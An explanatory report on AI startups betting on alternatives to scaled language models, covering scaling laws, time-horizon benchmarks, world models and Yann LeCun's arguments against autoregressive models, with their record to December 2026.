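# Startups betting on alternatives to scaled language models

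## What scaled language models are, and which part each startup wants to change

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on these models. Their makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have improved them mainly by giving them more adjustable numbers, more text to learn from and more computing power to learn with. A language model improved in this way is a *scaled language model*.

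A smaller group of companies has raised large sums on the view that this approach is wrong, or that it costs far more than it needs to. The best known are AMI Labs in Paris, World Labs in San Francisco, Liquid AI in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Sakana AI in Tokyo and Inception in Redwood City, California. They object to quite different things, though people often group them together, and some keep most of the standard method.

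### The standard recipe

Software first cuts text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. Each token is roughly a word or part of a word, and every model has a fixed set of them. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. The numbers that determine the changes are the model's parameters. Small models have a billion or two, and the largest have far more.

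Most language models are transformers, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. One of those researchers, Llion Jones, later co-founded Sakana AI. The transformer's central operation is attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, the network computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the earlier tokens' values. In "the trophy would not fit in the case because it was too big", "it" refers to the trophy, and a large weight between the two words adds that information to the network's representation of "it".

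Attention takes a lot of computation because the network compares every token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 2,000 tokens needs about two million. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who advises Sakana AI, said at the company's symposium in Tokyo in October 2026 that a text a thousand times longer takes a million times the computation, and gave this as one reason data centres need such enormous investment (Sakana AI, 2026). Computation grows with the square of the text's length only in the attention step; in the rest of the network, it grows in proportion to the length.

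Training begins with random parameters. The network reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The error at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows, so the error is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. An algorithm then calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the error, and shifts them all slightly. Because the correct answers are already in the text, nobody has to label it, and developers can train on trillions of tokens. To generate text after training, the model picks a token from its own probabilities, adds it to the end and runs again. This process is called autoregressive because each new token depends on all those before it.

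After this stage, called pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of the behaviour it should show. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes these stages for LFM3-1.7B, a small model the company released in October 2026. It reports pre-training on 22 trillion tokens and fine-tuning on another 1.75 trillion, made up of chats, worked reasoning and records of a model using software tools. Reinforcement learning then covered mathematics, code and database queries, with a penalty for long-winded answers.

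The same model gives a convenient example of how developers count the cost. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and a rule of thumb puts it at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, so its pre-training took about 6 × 1.7 billion × 22 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need almost 18 years for that, and a thousand such chips would need about six and a half days. The rule leaves out the extra computation that attention needs over long texts,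 and it does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model also has to generate all its attempts. Because the rule multiplies parameters by tokens, a developer could have used the same amount of computation to train a model with ten times the parameters on a tenth of the tokens.

Which split is best, and how much a bigger budget buys, are questions for scaling laws. A scaling law is a measured formula for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data or computing power grow. A common form is

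error = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the part of the error that no amount of scaling removes, because text is never fully predictable. If the exponent a is 0.3, ten times as many parameters halve the second term, and the next halving takes another factor of ten. So returns diminish, but they do so along a smooth curve, and a laboratory can fit that curve on cheap models and then estimate what an expensive one will achieve before paying for it. The formula covers prediction error only. How far a lower error turns into better reasoning or more useful work is a separate matter, and much of the quarrel between the startups and the large laboratories is about that.

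### Four choices inside the recipe

The recipe for scaled language models combines four largely independent choices: what the model predicts (the next token), which network does the predicting (the transformer), the order in which it produces output (left to right) and how developers make progress (one ever larger training run). A startup can replace any of these and keep the rest.

AMI Labs wants to change what the model predicts. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company's chairman, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, regards large language models as a dead end. The company's own statement is milder. AMI Labs grants that generative models, which predict the data itself, have been "astonishingly successful" with language, but argues that they do poorly with data from cameras and other sensors because so much of it is unpredictable. A network that predicts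 the next frame of a street video pixel by pixel must predict the position of every leaf. AMI Labs wants its networks to predict a representation of what comes next, which can omit the leaves but include an oncoming car.

World Labs has also moved away from words, but its model Atlas still produces the full visible detail of a scene, which AMI Labs would not do. Atlas generates images, video and depth maps (pictures that record how far away each point is). World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) calls the model a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer", which means that it builds a sequence one element at a time, as a language model does, but an element can be a whole image. Atlas makes each image by starting from noise and cleaning it up over several steps.

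Liquid AI keeps token prediction but changes the network. Of the 24 layers in LFM3-1.7B, 13 are short convolutions, which mix each token only with a few close neighbours. Five more use attention over a window of 256 tokens, and six use attention over the whole text. A network that combines some attention layers with a larger number of layers that need less computation is called a hybrid model. State-space models also reduce computation. They carry a fixed-size memory forward from token to token instead of looking back over the whole text, so the ten-thousandth token takes no more computation to process than the tenth. But a fixed-size memory must discard something when the text is long, which is a good reason for designers to keep a few full attention layers.

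Inception wants to change the order in which text is generated. Its Mercury models are diffusion language models, which start with a block of masked or noisy text and fill in many positions at once over several passes. An autoregressive model must run its network 100 times to write 100 tokens, while a diffusion model that settles ten tokens per pass needs only ten runs, though each run takes more work because it processes the whole block. Chips run parallel work more efficiently than steps that must happen one after another, so Inception sells its models on speed and price. This approach does not require a different or smaller network.

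Sakana AI wants to change how the field makes progress. When it announced a laboratory for self-improving AI, it rejected what it called "brute-forcing monolithic models". The alternatives it works on include model merging, which combines the weights or layers of existing models into a new one without training from scratch, and orchestration, in which a system divides a task among several models and combines their answers. It also uses evolutionary search, which generates many variants of a program or model, keeps the ones that score best, varies those and repeats. David Ha, its chief executive, argued at the Tokyo symposium that biological intelligence arose under scarcity and that evolution favours whatever does more with less, so adding computing power and data cannot be the only approach. This argument is suggestive at most, because the fact that scarcity produced brains does not show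 that abundance would fail to produce something as good.

### Two meanings of "world model"

AMI Labs and World Labs both say that they build world models, but they mean very different things by the term. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives short definitions from both founders. For LeCun, a world model enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, wrote that such models learn "the statistical structure of space and time". Her examples were how light falls on a surface and how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured.

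LeCun's definition describes an internal predictor. An agent proposes an action, the model predicts the state that would follow, and the agent compares several such predictions before it acts. The predictions need not be visible to anyone or detailed. Schmidhuber, who drew a diagram of such a system in 1990, illustrated this at the Tokyo symposium with a person planning a trip to Paris, who thinks of the taxi, the airport and the check-in desk but does not simulate the hand movement needed to pick up the phone. Li's examples suggest instead a generated scene that a person can look at and move through, where missing detail is a defect.

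Li defines world models more broadly. In an essay that O'Brien quotes, Li sorts them into renderers, which aim to produce a convincing picture; simulators, which reproduce the physical structure of a place well enough to train a robot in it; and planners, which predict what a robot or agent should do. Planners are close to what LeCun means by a world model, although his predict the result of an action rather than which action to take. Li says renderers are the most commercially viable today but can't be trusted to teach robots much.

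### The five labs in December 2026

| Lab | Founders | Founded | Base | What it changes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Alexandre LeBrun and others | 2025 | Paris | Thing predicted: representations, not words or pixels | In research; no public product plans as of September |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li, Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall, Christoph Lassner | 2024 | San Francisco | Thing predicted: images, video and 3D, not mainly words | Part of the chipmaker AMD since November |
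| Liquid AI | Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini, Daniela Rus | 2023 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Network: hybrid, not pure transformer | Released the small LFM3 models in October |
| Inception | Stefano Ermon, Aditya Grover, Volodymyr Kuleshov | 2024 | Redwood City, California | Order of generation: diffusion, not one token at a time | Selling Mercury 3 since October |
| Sakana AI | David Ha, Ren Ito, Llion Jones | 2023 | Tokyo | Way of making progress: evolution, merging and orchestration | Selling Sakana Fugu; preparing its own language model |

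Sources disagree about when AMI Labs was founded. Aleph, a startup directory, gives 2025, while *AMI Labs*, a page by the investor Serena, gives 2026. The earlier year fits O'Brien's report that LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start the company. World Labs is no longer strictly a startup, because AMD has bought it. AMD announced on November 16 that the purchase was complete, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) gives the price as $8.2 billion.

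All five startups are only partly alternatives to scaled language models. Liquid AI and Inception make language models and sell them as such. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* presents Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1, as a success of scaling. The company concludes that the scaling laws of autoregressive models also hold for diffusion, but two models from different years, with many other changes between them, are thin evidence for a law. World Labs writes that scaling has driven most progress in modern AI and expects Atlas to keep improving with more training compute.

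Sakana AI has moved closer to the standard recipe. Its orchestration product, Fugu, depends on leading models trained by others, which it combines with the company's own. At the October symposium, the company announced that it would also pre-train its own language models, starting with a small one it hopes to release in spring 2027. Ha described pre-training as one of three pillars of an independent Japanese AI industry, along with orchestration and adapting models to Japanese values.

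Of the five labs, only AMI Labs rejects generating words or pixels as the basis of machine intelligence. It also has the least to show in public. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch report, reports that Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice president for world models, described a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products.

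## The case for continuing to scale language models

Supporters of scaling argue that it is the only approach to AI whose results a laboratory can estimate before paying for them, and that models with lower prediction error have so far also been better at the tasks people want them to do. Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who worked on the original study of scaling laws at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, and based its strategy on those laws.

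### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The error followed a power law in each of the quantities they increased. For training compute C, divided in the best way between model size and data, they found

error = (C₀ / C)ᵃ, with a ≈ 0.05,

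where C₀ is a constant that depends partly on how software cuts the text into tokens. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters alone and 0.095 for tokens alone. The trends ran over several orders of magnitude without a visible bend. The network's proportions hardly mattered: a wide, shallow transformer and a narrow, deep one reached nearly the same error if they had the same number of parameters.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by about 0.89. The table below applies this to a model that starts with an error of 3. The last column converts the error into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

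| Training compute | Error | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12.0% |

Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the one before and lowers the error by less, from 0.33 to 0.29 and then to 0.26. Halving the error would take about a million times the computing power. These returns are poor, but a laboratory can plan around them, which it can't do with an untried design. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

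They also made an expensive mistake by advising developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to check this. In one experiment, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, giving the larger models less text to stay within the budget. At each budget, the models' error was lowest at an intermediate size. This best size grew at the same rate as the best amount of text, so a developer with ten times the computing power should make each about 3.2 times larger.

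Part of the discrepancy came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for every model. They took their figures for short runs from partway through long ones, before the rate had come down, so those figures overstated the error.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same computing power used to train an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better on a large range of tests, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where it answered 67.5% of questions correctly, over seven points more than Gopher. It also cost less to run because it was smaller.

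The general form of these laws has lasted better than the details. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), rebuilt part of the data and disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. Developers also no longer aim for Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, since those who expect heavy use will spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, for example, was trained on almost 13,000 tokens per parameter. The laws describe transformers, so matched-compute comparisons are needed to determine whether another design would have a lower curve.

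### The bitter lesson

Supporters of scaling also appeal to history, usually by citing *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power does best by building in what people already know about a problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

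Chess is the classic case. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton recalls that the losing researchers dismissed this as brute force. In *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak lists Go, speech recognition and computer vision as further cases.

This history may be a limited guide to other problems. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Few problems outside games are like that. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's account of the past but asks where it stops applying. Robots that learn by physical trial and error, such as by dropping plates, are probably close to that limit.

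The lesson also has limited relevance to the startups. In chess, the losing methods relied on hand-written knowledge of the game, such as which positions are strong. The winning methods had plenty of structure too, and attention is itself a built-in structure. AMI Labs, Inception and Liquid AI propose other general ways to learn from data, rather than writing facts about the world into their networks by hand. Sutton's argument counts against them only if their designs gain less from extra computing power. Language models themselves rely heavily on human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. The essay supports backing general methods that improve with computing power much more strongly than it supports backing next-token prediction in particular.

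### What laboratories now scale

Kaplan and Hoffmann measured only pre-training, but by 2026 "scaling" covered much more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists four sources of progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, extra computation when the model is used, and scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps.

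Reinforcement learning uses computing power to produce training data, because the model learns from its own scored attempts. This works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, for example by running code against tests or verifying a formal proof.

A model can also use more computation on each question by writing a chain of thought before it answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10¹³ operations to write an answer of 200 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 250 times as many operations. A model can also attempt the same problem repeatedly. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, though that helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt.

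The paradigm has changed in a way that partly supports both sides. Sceptics who said that larger models and more text would not be enough have a point, since the laboratories did add other methods. Supporters can reply that these methods are general and improve with more computing power, as Sutton recommended. Success in 2026 is not direct evidence for the curves of 2020 and 2022, because those curves don't cover reinforcement learning or long reasoning.

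### The record to December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses; agents usually finish much faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer would be, and someone who knew the code well would need less.

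*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The results also count against LeCun's argument that a language model's small errors compound as its output gets longer.

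Two reanalyses tested how reliable these numbers are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes the early part of METR's trend look better than it was. This does not explain the growth since March 2025, all of which was above 30 minutes.

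METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, up from the previous record of 169, according to that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*. That gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

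The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. It tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best agent still fell short on most projects, but the top score had risen more than sixteenfold.

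Progress in mathematics was even faster. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, though Todd noted in October that formal validation could take several years. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. This result makes it hard to maintain that language models can only recombine solutions they have seen.

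Progress is slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to other fields.

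Time horizons are also shorter for everyday work inside the laboratories. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's longest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two at 80% success and finds a wider gap, with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is right that benchmark horizons should not be read as describing everyday work. But the internal figures are also rising quickly. In March, OpenAI's agents finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer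 ones.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Predictions that progress was about to level off have done badly. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were mixed. One was that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standing.

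Some optimists have also been wrong, expecting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that actual progress had been about 65% as fast, a figure they later raised to 75%. And a trend that has held so far may not hold next year. Still, so many earlier predictions of a plateau were wrong that anyone who predicts one now needs to explain why it should come at this point.

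A newer argument for scaling is that models increasingly do the research that produces better models, which could lead to recursive self-improvement. METR assessed this at Anthropic in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. AI's own contribution was probably the largest cause, and METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

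### Cost, text and the physical world

Cost is the hardest objection for supporters of scaling to deny, since their own scaling laws imply it. But customers are paying for the models. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, five months before superforecasters had expected them to reach $90 billion. Scaled models are therefore not too expensive to be useful. But revenue is not profit, so this doesn't show that they are worth what they cost to build. Nor does it show whether a different design would have done the same work for a tenth of the money, as Liquid AI and Inception are betting.

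Under Hoffmann's rule, model size and data should grow together, so training with 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute would take 100 times its text, or 140 trillion tokens, and the supply of text worth learning from is limited. Reinforcement learning has partly solved this problem, because a model that practises on checkable problems makes its own training data. Gains in mathematics and code suggest that this works very well in those fields. The shortage remains for work that depends on taste or judgment, and METR's results on designing evaluations are a warning that practice on checkable problems may not carry over.

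The record of scaled language models includes almost no evidence about physical tasks. METR tests software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the Remote Labor Index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet. A score of 100% on both would not show whether a model could guide a robot through an unfamiliar kitchen. METR expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. AMI Labs and World Labs have focused on this gap, and nothing that scaled language models achieved in 2026 shows that this was a mistake.

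## LeCun's case against language models, and the company he founded on it

In the late 1980s, Yann LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use to interpret images. He later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. LeCun accepts that language models are useful but denies that scaling them up will produce human-level intelligence. His best-known argument, which has held up least well, is that their errors multiply as an answer gets longer. He also argues that text contains too little information about the world and that the models can't plan.

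### Compounding errors

LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, put the argument in one formula. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 500 tokens has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he granted that training can reduce e but said it can't eliminate the problem. The chance of a correct answer halves about every 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

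The algebra is correct, so the dispute is over whether it describes real models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. A later version of LeCun's slide includes the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

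Recovery from errors makes a large difference. Miranda suggests treating the model as either on track or off track at each step. If it strays with probability e and returns with probability r, its chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e at 0.01 and r at 0.05, that is 83%, however long the answer. A model can often recover when it runs its code against tests or rereads its reasoning, because only the final result has to be right. It can't recover when every token has to be right, as in a long table of figures. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defends the idea of compounding errors, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake, which is the point in dispute.

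In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that these account for most of the risk of error. But concentrating the risk does not by itself make long answers more reliable. If a 500-token answer contains five errors on average, its chance of containing none is below 1% whether the risk is spread equally over all 500 tokens or over only 45 of them. Their reply to LeCun works only if the number of high-risk tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, which they propose but have not measured.

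Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors build up. They gave models a dictionary assigning numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Each turn required only a lookup and an addition, with no outside knowledge or planning. Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and larger models had the same weakness. So the errors were not independent, but their dependence made the results worse than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then collapsed faster than independent errors would explain.

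Training models to reason before they answer largely removed the problem. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes no longer led to new ones in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, though prompting a model to write out a chain of thought was not enough on its own. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps under LeCun's formula. These models still generate one token at a time, so the improvement did not require the redesign he had in mind.

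Software around a model can lower the error rate further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each step until one answer leads by a set number of votes. If a model gets a step right 99% of the time and its samples err independently, requiring a four-vote lead gives the wrong answer about once in 100 million steps. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But voting does not help when a model makes the same mistake every time, and few real tasks can be split so cleanly into single steps.

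METR's 27-hour time horizons and Claude's computer-checked proof are further evidence that long outputs need not collapse. LeCun's formula has failed as a limit on what autoregressive models can do, but it is still a fair warning about models that write at length without checking their work.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's argument about data compares the text that a language model learns from with what a small child sees. He repeated the arithmetic in September 2026 at ECCV, a computer vision conference, in a talk that 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* gives in Chinese translation. A typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each. That is a little under 10¹⁴ bytes, and a person would need about 400,000 years to read it. A child's two optic nerves together have about two million fibres, each of which carries roughly one byte per second. At 11 waking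 hours a day, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is

2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

The published translation has 60,000 waking hours, which must be a mistake, because four years contain only about 35,000 hours in all. LeCun concludes that no system trained only on text can reach human-level intelligence, however well it scores in mathematics and programming.

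Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child's view barely changes from one moment to the next, and video software uses this redundancy to shrink raw footage a hundredfold or more. Text shrinks much less. If the child's 10¹⁴ bytes shrank to 10¹², they would amount to about 1% of the model's text. LeCun can reply that the eye has already compressed the signal, because tens of millions of light-sensitive cells feed only about a million nerve fibres. But a child who stares at a wall for a minute still receives much the same signal throughout. Children born blind receive no visual data and still learn how objects behave, partly through touch, so the quantity of visual data can't be what matters most.

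LeCun's argument is stronger when he points out how little practice people need. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher almost without instruction. Carmakers have billions of hours of recordings but no car that can drive itself everywhere, and nobody sells a robot that can do general housework. This is Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people consider difficult, such as chess, are much easier for machines than things any animal can do.

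Generative models could still be the right design even if LeCun is right about text. A developer who accepts his argument can train on video and still predict pixels or tokens. LeCun avoids predicting pixels for a separate reason, which is that camera data is unpredictable.

### Planning, and the design of 2022

LeCun also argues that language models can't plan because they "can't predict the consequences of their actions" (quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). A model chooses each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. That procedure doesn't require it to work out what would follow from each choice and compare the results, which LeCun wants a machine to do before it acts.

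He described how in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A preview of his ideas, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists six modules:

- Perception uses signals from sensors to estimate the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts how the state would change after a given action.
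- The cost module gives each state a number that measures how bad it is for the agent. Designers fix one part of this module, which covers such things as damage and wasted energy. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
- Short-term memory stores current and predicted states, along with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

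Planning then becomes a problem of minimisation. Starting from the current state s₀, the actor looks for the actions a₀, a₁ and so on that give the lowest value of

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₘ), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).

Here C is the cost, Pred is the world model, and m is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Software can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost, so the actor can gradually improve the whole sequence, much as training improves a network's parameters. The agent carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Engineers have long controlled machines this way and call it model-predictive control. LeCun's main addition is to learn the world model from video and other sensor data with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts representations instead of pixels.

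A longer task needs several levels of prediction. Meta AI's example is a cook making crêpes. The upper level predicts that the cook will mix the ingredients, pour the batter and flip the crêpe. Each step becomes a goal for a lower level, which plans the hand movements. Precise predictions of a hand's path are accurate only for a short time, while the upper level's coarser prediction holds for the whole recipe.

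Errors can also accumulate in this design, because each state the world model predicts is the input to its next prediction. Planning at a coarser level and replanning after every action both help, but LeCun's 2023 slides still listed planning with an inaccurate world model as a problem to solve. Meta AI also acknowledged in 2022 that the details of the critic, the configurator and the memory were unresolved. The paper proposed a research programme, which is not evidence that such a machine would outperform a language model.

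Language models have meanwhile acquired a rougher way of planning. A coding agent writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, so it learns the consequences of an action by taking it. Before acting, it can also write out several plans in its chain of thought and compare them. This works well in software, where a failed attempt usually does little harm and is easy to undo, but badly for a robot carrying a glass, where a failed attempt could break the glass. LeCun's argument remains strong for physical tasks, but he was wrong to apply it to all planning.

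### How his predictions have fared

Some entries in the table from LeCun's 2023 slides fairly described that year's models. But he presented the weaknesses as consequences of the autoregressive design, which the models of 2026 share, so his claims can be checked against the newer models.

| LeCun's view in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models are not good at reasoning or mathematics | Wrong: they have settled long-standing open problems |
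| They are not good at using tools such as search engines and databases | Wrong: agents now depend on such tools |
| They can't take account of events after their training | Wrong in practice: they can look up recent information |
| They can't be made factual | Partly right: they still state falsehoods |
| Only a major redesign can stop errors from ruining long answers | Wrong: reasoning and checking have greatly extended the tasks they can finish |
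| Robots can't clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can, and no car drives itself everywhere | Still true |
| Scaling up autoregressive models will not produce human-level AI | Undecided |

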